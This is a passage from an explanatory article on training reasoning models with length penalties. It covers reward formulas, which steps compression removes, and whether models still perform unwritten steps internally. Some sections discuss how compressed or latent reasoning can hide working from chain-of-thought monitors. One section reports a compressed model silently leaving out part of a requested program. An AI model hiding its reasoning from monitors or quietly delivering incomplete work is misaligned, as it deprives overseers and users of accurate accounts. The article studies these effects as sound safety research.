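| Correct, 800 tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.845 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |

The first two rewards always favour the shortest correct response. Once the model has learned to write 600 tokens, the next group of responses will be shorter and the shortest of them will again score highest, so the pressure has no built-in end point. ThinkPrune's pressure ends once responses fit within the limit. With a limit of 1,200 tokens, all three correct responses would score 1. L1-Exact penalizes the 600-token response in this example for being too short, but with a target of 500 tokens that response would score highest.

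The rewards also differ in how they score wrong answers. Arora and Zanette give all of them 0. Under Kimi's rule, a wrong response would score −0.10 at 1,000 tokens and 0 at 500, so a model that cannot solve a problem scores higher by giving up early. L1-Exact can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A correct response that misses its target length by more than 3,333 tokens loses over 1 point, which puts it below a wrong response of exactly the requested length. Targets go up to 4,000 tokens, so this could happen if, for example, the model answers an easy question in 100 tokens when the prompt asks for 4,000.

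To obtain a model that treats the number as a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck continued training with a second reward, L1-Max. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

α × (budget − n) + 0.5,

held between 0 and 1. With a budget of 800 tokens and the same α, the three correct responses would get 0.56, 0.50 and 0.44. The model gains by using less than its budget, and a correct answer slightly over it still beats a wrong one.

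The rewards in the table depend only on whether the answer is correct and how many tokens the response took, so none of them gives credit for the information in a trace. Suppose two traces for the pens problem are identical except that one also includes the sentence "my colleague's figure is 7.20, so I will go with that". Arora and Zanette's reward and Kimi's both score the trace without the sentence higher. ThinkPrune scores the two equally if both fit within its token limit.

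Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealized setting, where the model can give any probability to any possible response and every question has at least one correct response. The best model under their objective is then always correct, but it also puts all its probability on the shortest correct responses. In the pens example, it would write only "7.20". A real model still needs written steps on hard problems. Such a reward therefore favours keeping a written step only if the model is less accurate without it. If the model can perform the step in its layers, the reward favours leaving it out.

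### When the weight of the penalty cancels out

The weight α is supposed to let developers choose how strongly to favor brevity. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's recipe does, can cancel its effect. Suppose the model answers correctly every time and the group contains only the responses of 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. With α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's rewards are 0.955, 0.90 and 0.845. DeepSeek's formula turns them into scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and any other positive α would give the same scores.

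With α = 0.02, the rewards are 0.995, 0.990 and 0.985. The differences are a tenth as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the scores are again 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Arora and Zanette give a more general case in which the rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation α/√12, so the shortest response scores

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73,

whatever the value of α. For comparison, in a group where half the responses are correct and length does not count, a correct response scores 1. Saving some tokens on an easy question can thus push the model harder than getting a difficult one right.

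The weight cancels completely only when every answer in the group is correct. When the example includes the wrong response again, most of the standard deviation comes from the difference between right and wrong responses, and the gap between the shortest and longest correct responses is 0.28 when α is 0.2 and 0.62 when α is 0.4.

Without a length term, questions that the model always gets right do not train it directly. With a length penalty, they do, because correct responses of different lengths get different rewards, and the division magnifies even a tiny difference. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply. They therefore leave it out and only subtract the average reward of the other responses. In the group of three correct answers, the shortest then scores 0.082 when α is 0.2 and 0.0082 when α is 0.02, so the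 score again depends on the penalty's weight.

Aggarwal and Welleck used GRPO, a training algorithm that normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. The weight on the length term should therefore cancel in their all-correct groups too. This is likely to do less damage because their reward pushes responses towards the length given in the prompt, which may be longer than what the model would otherwise write.

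### How much the penalties save

Arora and Zanette trained two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Training used 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each, and took about 20 hours. With the weight α set to 0.1, the larger model (7 billion parameters) went from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens on MATH-500 and lost 1% accuracy. With α = 0.2, it went from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and lost 2%, which is less than one of that set's 30 questions. The highest weight they tried, 0.4, reduced accuracy more, which they attribute to responses shrinking faster than the model could adapt.

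Only part of this saving comes from the penalty. Responses on both sets became shorter even without it (α = 0), perhaps because the models had not been trained with reinforcement learning before or because the training problems were too easy. Training with α = 0.2 made responses 22% shorter on AIME and 77% shorter on GSM8K than training with α = 0, which is a fairer measure of the penalty's effect. Responses shortened most on easy questions, as the researchers intended. A single penalty produced both reductions because it compares each response only with others to the same question.

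Aggarwal and Welleck's 1.5-billion-parameter model does surprisingly well with short traces. In one comparison on four sets of competition problems, the L1-Max version averaged 47.8% accuracy with 816 tokens, while GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with 840. Their model had been trained on 40,000 competition problems, so this does not show that it reasons better than GPT-4o in general. Compared with the same base model trained with a 4,000-token limit but no length reward, the L1-Exact version was about one percentage point less accurate, and L1-Max was about equally accurate.

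The model also keeps roughly to its length targets. Aggarwal and Welleck report an average deviation of about 3% on mathematics, but this understates the error because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions the average deviation reached about 40%, mainly because the model fell short of large targets when long reasoning was of little use.

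Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models with three of these rewards on the same 2,223 competition problems, which makes the reductions easier to compare. They then measured trace length on seven decision tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's records. ThinkPrune shortened the traces of Qwen3-8B by 42% and those of Olmo3-7B by 29%. The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's by 65%, and L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's by around 70%. The Kimi penalty's larger reduction than ThinkPrune's is consistent with its design, which favours shorter traces even when they are already short, but the limit and weight that researchers choose also affect the result. The models were trained to shorten their traces only on mathematics, but their traces also became shorter on medical and financial decisions.

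Developers have used such rewards in models meant for general use. Arora and Zanette note that the technical report for Kimi k1.5 describes a length penalty during reinforcement learning, though they found no adjustable weight in it like their α. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, gives more detail. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained the model for about 300 steps with L1-Exact to teach it to follow the number, then for about 100 steps with L1-Max to shorten its reasoning further where possible. They say they did this because of cost and because reasoning models tend to think too much or too little.

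Other researchers have changed who sets the budget or how the model keeps track of it. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to predict a budget for each question and then answer within it. The paper argues that reasoning models must already have some sense of how much a problem requires, because they write more on harder ones. *BudgetThinker* (2025) uses special control tokens and two stages of training to make a model follow a budget more closely. Better estimates may avoid impossible limits, but both methods still define the budget as a number of tokens.

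### Training on shortened traces

Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce short traces that lead to correct answers. Arora and Zanette tried the simplest version, sampling eight responses to each of their 3,200 problems and keeping the shortest correct one. This gave about 2,200 examples for the smaller model and about 2,500 for the larger one. The other problems had no usable answer among the eight, so this kind of selection probably tilts the training set towards easy questions.

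They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make a preferred response more likely relative to another. For each problem, the preferred response was the shortest correct one and the other was the longest correct one. Both methods gave a worse balance of accuracy and length than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit. DPO shortened responses meaningfully at only one of the three learning rates tested. This is one set of experiments on two models, but it suggests that selecting short correct responses for training is less effective than rewarding them during reinforcement learning.

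Han and colleagues obtained better results by prompting the model to keep its responses within a token budget. To find a good budget for each training question, they started from the length of an ordinary response and halved the budget repeatedly until the answer became wrong or the response stopped getting shorter. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training, on the responses it had written under these budgets. After training, it no longer needed a budget in the prompt. On GSM8K, its average response fell from 242 to 140 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.6%. When they trained it with DPO instead, responses were a little longer than 140 tokens and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

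The gain was largest on a variant of GSM8K in which the question already contains the answer. Accuracy rose from 65% to 78%, while responses shrank from 251 to 78 tokens. Before training, the model had done better on this set when it answered directly than when it reasoned step by step, so at least some of the text that training removed had been lowering its accuracy.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to write drafts that keep only the critical steps, an approach they call Draft-Thinking. Xu and colleagues found that models draft poorly without examples to copy, and this training could address that weakness. But a reader may need more steps than the model needs to answer accurately.

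Developers can also edit traces a model has already written and train on the edited versions. They might delete words that contribute little to the answer, have another model rewrite the trace piece by piece, or remove steps with low entropy, meaning those in which the model was almost certain of each next token. In the pens trace, the line 4 × 2 = 8 is highly predictable once the model has written 12/3 = 4, so a rule based on entropy would probably delete it even if a reader needed it. Rewriting gives developers more control over content, because they can instruct the rewriter to shorten the wording but keep every step. They can't specify this with a reward that only counts tokens and checks the answer.

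## What disappears from the text?

Before length-penalized training, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page to add 1 and 1. It counted apples, blocks and fingers, moved along a number line, considered Boolean algebra and cited the Peano axioms, and each time it arrived at 2. After training with the strongest penalty (α = 0.4), its trace had three sentences, in which it identified both numbers as 1, added them and gave the sum as 2. The removed text was clearly repetition, because the shorter trace still has everything a reader needs to follow the answer.

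On harder questions, the same penalty removed repetition, but probably also some text that had been helping the model. On GSM8K, the average response shrank from 1,626 to 106 tokens and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 82.3%. On MATH-500, responses shrank from 4,044 to 1,719 tokens and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3%.

### Checks and second attempts

Researchers often count telltale words to find out what kind of text disappears. Arora and Zanette counted an average of 19.1 instances of backtracking per MATH-500 answer before training and 6.4 after training with the strongest penalty, a fall of 67%. But the answers also became less than half as long. Per 1,000 tokens, backtracking fell by about a fifth, from about 4.7 instances to 3.7.

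*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) gives counts for seven behaviours. The researchers trained a small mathematics model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a length penalty that depends on how often the model solves each question. They then counted phrases typical of each behaviour in 2,500 pairs of responses from before and after training. The trained model's responses were 49% as long on average, so a behaviour that shrank in proportion to the text would keep about 49% of its count. The last column of the table corrects for length by dividing the share kept by 49%.

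| Behaviour | Before | After | Share kept | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of phrases, calculations or questions | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% | −5% |
| Exploration ("what if", "suppose") | 82.9 | 43.2 | 52% | +6% |
| Conclusions ("therefore", "thus") | 36.6 | 17.0 | 46% | −5% |
| Backtracking ("wait", "actually") | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% | −22% |
| Planning ("first", "then") | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45% | −8% |
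| Problem setup ("given that", "we have") | 17.1 | 7.9 | 46% | −6% |
| Verification ("check", "verify") | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% | −31% |

Only verification and backtracking fell much faster than the text as a whole. Exploration kept a larger share of its count than planning did and became slightly more frequent per token, so the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the model kept its planning while giving up "exploratory wandering". The keywords are also crude, because "first" and "then" occur in all sorts of sentences and a model can check a result without writing "check".

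A later experiment that applied Arora and Zanette's reward to other small models suggests why backtracking disappears first. On average, among correct responses to the same question, the longest used "wait" more often per token than the shortest. Rewarding short responses therefore also discourages backtracking.

Reasoning can contain less backtracking without missing useful work. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that correct traces in mathematics nearly always contained fewer backtracks than incorrect ones, even among traces of similar length. A model that reaches the right answer directly has fewer mistakes to correct. But the comparison doesn't involve compression, so it can't show whether a model trained to shorten its reasoning has become more direct or has stopped correcting itself.

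*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) examines what a model writes after it has found the answer. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, 116, and then checked it seven more times. One trained version made three such checks and another made none. The paper calls the checks unnecessary, which is true in hindsight, but if the first answer had been wrong, they might have caught the error. Word counts don't show whether the model still does some checking without writing it down.

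Some of the reduction in length comes from plainer wording. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) compared MATH-500 traces before and after training and found that the original model tended to explain a single idea at length, often more than once. The trained model did less unproductive backtracking and wrote more directly. A trace is as complete as before if the steps stay the same and only the sentences get shorter.

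### Calculations that move to the answer

The answer that follows a trace often goes through the working again, so a calculation can leave the trace without leaving the response.

In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed this in a model they trained in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only correct responses of up to 4,096 tokens and gave shorter ones more weight. In the second, they rewarded accuracy and penalized only very long responses. On MATH-500, their 7-billion-parameter model's response length fell from 4,181 to 1,078 tokens, while its accuracy fell by one point to 92.4%.

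On an AIME problem that they show in full, the original model did the algebra in its trace, went back over it several times, and worked out the solution again in the answer. The compressed model wrote only a plan in the trace and did the calculations in the answer. For the pens problem, the compressed model's trace would read "find the number of packs, price them, take off the discount", and its answer would contain 12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 and 8 × 0.9 = 7.20.

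All of these steps are still written in the answer, and the model can use the 4 and the 8 from there just as well as from its trace. Zhu and colleagues consider the result easier to interpret, and it probably is for a user who reads the answer. But a monitor that reads only the trace would find no working there, and a process test limited to the trace would count the steps as missing. Zhu and colleagues present the shift as a general change in the model's strategy but do not report how often it occurs.

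Reasoning can also be missing from the final answer. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, the version of Qwen3-8B that made no extra checks gave its final answer without summarizing its reasoning, so a user who saw only the answer would not see how the model reached it.

This also affects how researchers should measure compression. Zhu and colleagues count the tokens in the whole response. A study that counts only the trace will record a reduction in length whenever a calculation moves from the trace to the answer, even if the model writes just as much in total.

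### Deleting steps afterwards

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model trained with a length penalty could still answer correctly after its reasoning had shrunk by 90%. Training changes the model as well as the text, so this result doesn't show whether the original model needed the 90% that disappeared. A more direct test is to let a model finish its reasoning, delete parts of it, and then ask the model for the answer.

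Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, did this with a rule based on entropy. For a single token it is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the probability the model gave to each possible token w. If the model was certain, the entropy is 0, and if it was torn equally between two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit. Li and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and added up the entropies of the tokens in each step. They also propose a version that takes the average, so that a step doesn't score highly just because it is long.

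Li and colleagues then replaced the steps with the lowest entropy with a marker for a skipped step. The model received the question and what was left of its trace and wrote only the final answer. On 50 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its full accuracy of 74% with 80% of the steps deleted, though those steps made up only about 40% of the text. When they deleted steps at random, accuracy began to fall once 40% were gone. When they deleted the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no trace at all.

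In larger tests, accuracy fell slightly. Deleting 80% of the steps lowered it from 63.7% to 62.2% on 40,000 problems, and from 48.4% to 47.3% on another 90,000. Li and colleagues call these results almost identical, but with so many problems a drop of more than a point is unlikely to be chance. On AIME 2024, the same model fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of only two questions out of 30.

The paper also offers a proof that predictable steps are dispensable. If S is one step, A the answer and R the rest of the trace, then

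I(S; A | R) ≤ H(S),

where H(S) is the entropy of the step given the text before it. A step that the model was almost certain to write can add very little information about the answer to what the other steps already provide. For several deleted steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies, and this soon becomes too loose to be useful. If 100 deleted steps had an entropy of half a bit each, the limit would be 50 bits, but an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and can't contain more than 10. The case for deleting 80% of a trace therefore rests on the experiments.

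Those experiments show that the final answer did not depend on most of the deleted text, but not that the model performs the deleted steps silently. Suppose 4 × 2 = 8 is deleted from the pens trace and 8 × 0.9 = 7.20 remains. The model can copy 7.20 from the remaining line without multiplying anything. It could write that line because the earlier 8 was still in the trace. A model that never wrote the 8 would have to compute it some other way.

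On some questions, the whole trace makes so little difference that deleting parts of it reveals almost nothing. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, scored as follows.

| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 94.1% | 92.4% | 79.1% |
| 80% of steps deleted | 93.6% | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| No trace | 93.9% | 88.5% | 62.1% |

On GSM8K, the model did as well without a trace as with one. On AIME 2024, the steps left after deletion raised accuracy by 12 points compared with no trace. The bottom row, which has no trace, may still include written reasoning, because Li and colleagues count only tokens in the trace and the model can work through the problem in its answer.

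They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write shortened traces with markers for skipped steps. In the training examples, each marker replaced a step that had been deleted. When the trained model writes a marker, no step has been deleted, and a reader can't tell whether the model did anything at that point. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 85.0%, while the original scored 88.2% both with its full traces and with 80% of the steps deleted. The gap could mean that writing the steps helped, although the training itself may have done some harm. On AIME 2024, the trained model and the original with steps deleted both scored about 57%.

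The markers can also become meaningless. When the reward depended only on correct answers and a high proportion of skipped steps, the model produced far too many markers. Its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 51% and its traces grew longer. Li and colleagues had to add penalties for too many markers and for long responses.

### Work the model stops doing

Average accuracy can stay steady even when compression removes useful reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues compared answers to the same MATH-500 problems before and after compression, some correct answers had become wrong and some wrong ones had become correct. They think compression occasionally removed a useful intermediate step and in other cases removed misleading text.

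A spelling test shows more directly how a model can drop part of the task. Researchers asked Qwen3-4B how many spelling mistakes there were in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word ("independant"), before and after training it on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. After training with α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

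With 100 attempts for each version, the ten-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. Only about eight cases were paragraph-by-paragraph, but they are informative. The model chose this method at the start of the trace, so the training had affected its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

The answers got worse in these cases, but the traces were no less complete. The model made a superficial check and each trace described it, so a reader could have seen that the method was likely to miss a single wrong letter.

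The result was less reassuring in a programming test, where the model had to turn one method of a class (a named block of code within a larger unit) into a separate function and return the full program. On two of these tasks, the most heavily compressed version of the model often wrote the new function correctly but copied the class only up to where the old method had been, leaving out the rest.

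None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. The model had skipped code it only needed to copy, which takes many tokens and little thought, but the user received only part of the program they had asked for.

A language model that read the traces could not detect that methods would be missing from the answer. The model that wrote them may have decided to stop early to save tokens, in which case the trace left out a decision that shaped the result. Or it may have made no such decision and just become more likely to end its response once the difficult part was done.

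## Does the model still perform the steps it no longer writes?

Suppose a length penalty removes 4 × 2 = 8 from the pens trace and the answer is still 7.20. The model may have computed the 8 internally, or it may have reached 7.20 without computing it. Deleting a line from a finished trace, as Li and colleagues did, can't show which happened because later lines may already contain the result. Better evidence comes from models deliberately trained to stop writing their steps, and from examining activations while a model answers.

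### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a model to stop writing out its working on a task it could not have memorized. The model was GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. They first taught it to multiply by writing out partial products. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then 408 (with the digits of each number reversed, which makes them easier to predict). Then they deleted tokens from the start of the working in the training examples, eight more with each pass through the data, until the model had to answer without any written working.

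The written steps for a problem with two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens. When the model no longer wrote any of them, it still got 99% of these problems right and answered 11 times as fast. The same model trained without ever seeing written steps got 0% of these problems right, and only 29% of those with four-digit numbers.

The training set had 808,000 examples, which is about one in a trillion of the roughly 8 × 10^17 possible pairs of nine-digit numbers. The model must therefore have been calculating inside its layers, but the experiment doesn't show that it calculated the same partial products it used to write. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes the readable steps. They suggest looking for those steps in the activations but didn't look themselves.

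The training was also fragile. Removing 16 tokens at a time instead of eight made it fail on seven-digit numbers. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random starting point, yet one model learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. On eleven-digit numbers, the model could not do without all of its written steps, but a version that kept some of them was over 70% accurate at four times the original speed.

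Removing tokens from the end of the working first did much worse than removing them from the beginning first. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because the model can spread the missing early steps over all the tokens of the question, while the last steps depend on the earlier ones and so have to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the same method recovered only part of the accuracy gained by writing out the steps. The table shows the share of correct answers.

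| Model | Written working | Never trained on working | Working gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Phi-3 gained only three percentage points from the method, though it performed best of the four models when it could write out its steps. The typical working for these word problems is about 24 tokens, a tenth of the length for nine-digit multiplication, so length alone does not determine how hard it is to internalize the steps. Each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, unlike multiplication, which follows the same procedure every time.

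### Learning to merge steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) devised a training method that, like a length penalty, doesn't specify which steps to remove. They taught models to solve problems in a stated number of steps, then asked for solutions with one or two fewer. They added the shorter solutions that reached the right answer to the full ones, trained again and repeated the cycle five times. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use.

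At first the models were bad at skipping steps. In an algebra task with invented symbols, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right in only 8% of cases when it had to leave out one step. By the end, over 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. In an addition task, the full solutions added one digit at a time. The final model merged several digits into one step and needed 1.46 steps on average instead of 2.86, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 99.2%.

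The merged additions are decent evidence of internal work. If a model writes the sum of two three-digit numbers in one line and is nearly always right, it has processed all the digits internally. But Liu and colleagues examined only text and answers, so they can't tell whether the model still adds digit by digit or uses another method.

They also found that some models skipped steps without doing the work. A model trained only on full solutions left out steps when given algebra problems longer than any in its training, and these shortened solutions were often wrong. Further rounds of training made the shortened solutions more accurate. Without checking the result, a reader would have trouble telling whether a single shortened solution had merged a step or missed it.

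### How much can happen between two tokens?

A model with 12 layers replaced 246 tokens of working. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform, but the result is consistent with that limit if most of those tokens didn't depend on one another. In long multiplication, each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. A person writes these products one after another, but all 81 can be computed at the same time.

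Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of a model's computation by breaking it into simple operations on at most two numbers each and counting how many have to follow one another. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but has a depth of only ten, because the remaining numbers can be added in pairs in each round. Multiplication is also shallow, since the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits, according to a 1984 result they cite.

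They calculated upper limits for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, can do at most 4,490 operations in sequence before it produces a token, and the largest, with 27 billion, at most 11,662. A model with 27 times the parameters thus has only about 2.6 times the depth. Longer prompts hardly change the figure. For the largest model it is

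11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds 20 operations. These figures can't be read as numbers of reasoning steps, since one step such as 8 × 0.9 may take many operations, and the true depth may be lower than the limit.

Some problems can't be flattened in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed mathematical conjectures, no circuit of very low depth can solve such problems in general, even though an ordinary computer can solve them step by step in reasonable time. A model that has to do a lot of this planning should need to write something down.

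A length penalty can't raise this ceiling, because it changes a model's weights but not its layers, though it can lead a model to use more of the depth it already has. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* defines a version of the measure under which even aggressive length penalties leave depth unchanged. By that measure, the depth of models with public weights has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

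### Why some steps are hard to internalize

A model may have enough layers for a calculation and still fail to learn it without written steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the parity problem. The model is given a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give the product of certain ones, say the second, fourth, sixth and eighth, without being told which ones count. The problem is hard to learn because knowing three of the four relevant numbers reveals nothing about the answer.

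With written steps, the model can multiply the numbers in pairs and write each result, so everything it writes depends on only two earlier numbers. If it skips that layer of results, the next number depends on four inputs at once, and if it skips another layer, on eight. Li, Li and colleagues call the number of inputs that matter jointly the order of the dependency, r. For a simplified transformer with a single attention layer, they show that

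learning signal ∝ m^(−r),

where m is the number of tokens in the context. The signal is the part of each training update that points towards the relevant inputs. It shrinks exponentially as the order rises, while random noise in the updates doesn't shrink with the order. To make the signal stand out, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as

m^(2(r − 1)).

With 16 tokens, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, that is 256 examples for a dependency of order two and almost 17 million for order four.

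The theorem is about a very small model learning one artificial task. It doesn't directly describe length-penalized training, which starts from a large model that can already solve many of its problems. It also leaves a way around the barrier if the model's activations already hold the intermediate results, because the next step then still depends on only two things, even though no result appears in the text. Gradual removal may work for this reason. When the first eight tokens of a multiplication are removed, the model has to learn to do only that short part internally, and the rest of the working is still written out to guide it.

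Everyday questions often have low-order dependencies. In the paper's example, the answer to a question about the Louvre is "Europe". A full trace would pass through Paris and France, but a model can associate the museum directly with the continent, without the intermediate steps. When Li, Li and colleagues looked for groups of words that predict an answer better than any smaller group does, they found mostly weak ones in commonsense questions and much stronger ones in school mathematics. For general-knowledge questions, a correct answer without a trace is therefore weaker evidence of hidden steps.

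NatBool-DAG is a set of logic puzzles designed to exclude such shortcuts. Each puzzle is a short story about randomly named characters whose states depend on one another through AND, OR, XOR and NOT, and solving it takes three to ten steps. The names and connections change from puzzle to puzzle, so prior knowledge doesn't help.

They used the puzzles to test a way of training models to reason without words. The model gets a few placeholder tokens in place of the trace, and training adds a penalty when its internal state at a placeholder differs from the state it would have had at the corresponding written step:

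penalty = 1 − cos(c, t),

where c is the state at the placeholder and t the state at the written step. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and the penalty is then 0.

With this method, called ALiCoT, a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters solved 83.9% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% with placeholders alone. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 95.0% with ALiCoT, 77.9% with placeholders alone and 100% with a written trace. Each response took about eight tokens. The characters' states are binary, so if each puzzle asks for one state, guessing would get about half of them right, which makes 71.4% less impressive than it looks. In a parity task with 16 numbers, training with placeholders alone took up to 314,000 steps to reach full accuracy, while training with ALiCoT took at most 33,400.

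Both results suggest that models internalize steps much more easily when training shows them the steps, which a length penalty does not do.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

ALiCoT is a latent reasoning method, which means the model works through intermediate states without putting them into words. In one common design, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back into its first layer in place of a written token. It can repeat this several times before it answers.

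Feeding the state back in without first turning it into a word removes the limit on depth that ordinary models face. The next pass through the layers continues the same unreadable computation, so ten such passes allow roughly ten times the depth of one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* predicts that scaling up standard transformers will increase this depth only slowly, while designs that carry an unreadable state through the whole text will increase it greatly.

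Early versions trained the latent states only through the final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) gave individual latent steps their own training signals and reports that this made training more stable. That is consistent with ALiCoT, where step-by-step guidance works better than plain placeholders.

Someone who can inspect a model may still be able to detect reasoning steps it doesn't write. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) ran hint tests on models that reasoned in text and models that reasoned in latent states. For the latent models, monitors used either activations or latent states that another process had converted back into text. How well monitors detected reliance on the hint depended more on the task and their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. However, detecting one planted influence is easier than recovering all the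 reasoning steps, and ordinary users of commercial models can't access the models' internals.

### What ordinary models do without a trace

Models also combine steps internally without any training meant to make them do so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns they could label with a meaning, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin", even though the word "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

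Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is convincing evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because if the Texas features had merely been active while the model retrieved Austin directly from Dallas, replacing them should not have produced another state's capital. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step route, so even here the answer depended only partly on the intermediate step.

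*ADAG* (2026), which automates much of this kind of analysis, describes the route from city to state to capital as one of the best understood in language models. Other researchers had found a very similar route in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company.

A model's internal steps may differ from the ones it would have written. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum's rough size while another worked out its last digit, yet its explanation described carrying digits. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* mentions another example, in which Claude first settled on the answer to a calculation and then found steps that led to it.

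Compression could therefore remove a line such as "36 + 59 = 95, carry 1" without the model carrying the 1 internally instead. The model would still add the numbers, but by a method the line didn't describe, so anyone who searched the activations for a carried 1 might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped calculating.

Models can fail to combine facts they know when they don't write out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. Because the facts were new, the models could not have memorized the combined answer. Without a trace, they failed to connect two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. For example, a model might learn that an invented person lives in an invented town and that the town has an invented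 mayor, but be unable to name the mayor of the person's town without first writing down the town.

One plausible reason is that a model has to retrieve the first fact in an early enough layer to use it in looking up the second. Real facts, such as the capital of Texas, appear many times and in many wordings in training data, which may let a model retrieve them at more than one depth. Training on a few sentences about a new fact may not be enough for that. If this explanation is right, hidden steps should be most common where a model has had the most training.

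Direct answers to mathematics problems give a rough idea of how much work a model can do without writing it out. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five examples each and asked for answers to GSM8K problems with no working. GPT-3.5 got 3% right and GPT-4 got 44%. The two newer models that Xu and colleagues tested got more than half right. The prompts differed, and some answers to these well-known problems may have leaked into the training data, but most of the problems take several operations, and a model that writes one token can't show any of them. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

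### How to test a compressed model

In the pens example, a model trained to be brief could quite plausibly still compute the 8, because the calculation is short and models have seen many like it. To find out, researchers would have to look for the 8 in the activations, change it, and see whether the answer changes to match.

Researchers usually look for an unwritten step with a probe, a small program trained to predict a value from a model's activations. In this case the value would be the price before the discount. They would need many versions of the question in which this price and the final answer vary independently. For example, pens priced at 8 pounds with 10% off cost 7.20, and so do pens priced at 9 pounds with 20% off. If the probe predicts the right original price in both cases, its prediction can't be based on the final answer alone.

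Even an accurate probe would not show that the model uses the 8. The activations also contain the number of pens and the price of a pack, and a powerful enough probe could multiply these itself. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a simple probe and checking that it fails on a model that can't solve the problem. Even then, the model may compute the 8 and ignore it. If the prompt contains the colleague's note, the model could work out the price before the discount and still copy 7.20 from it.

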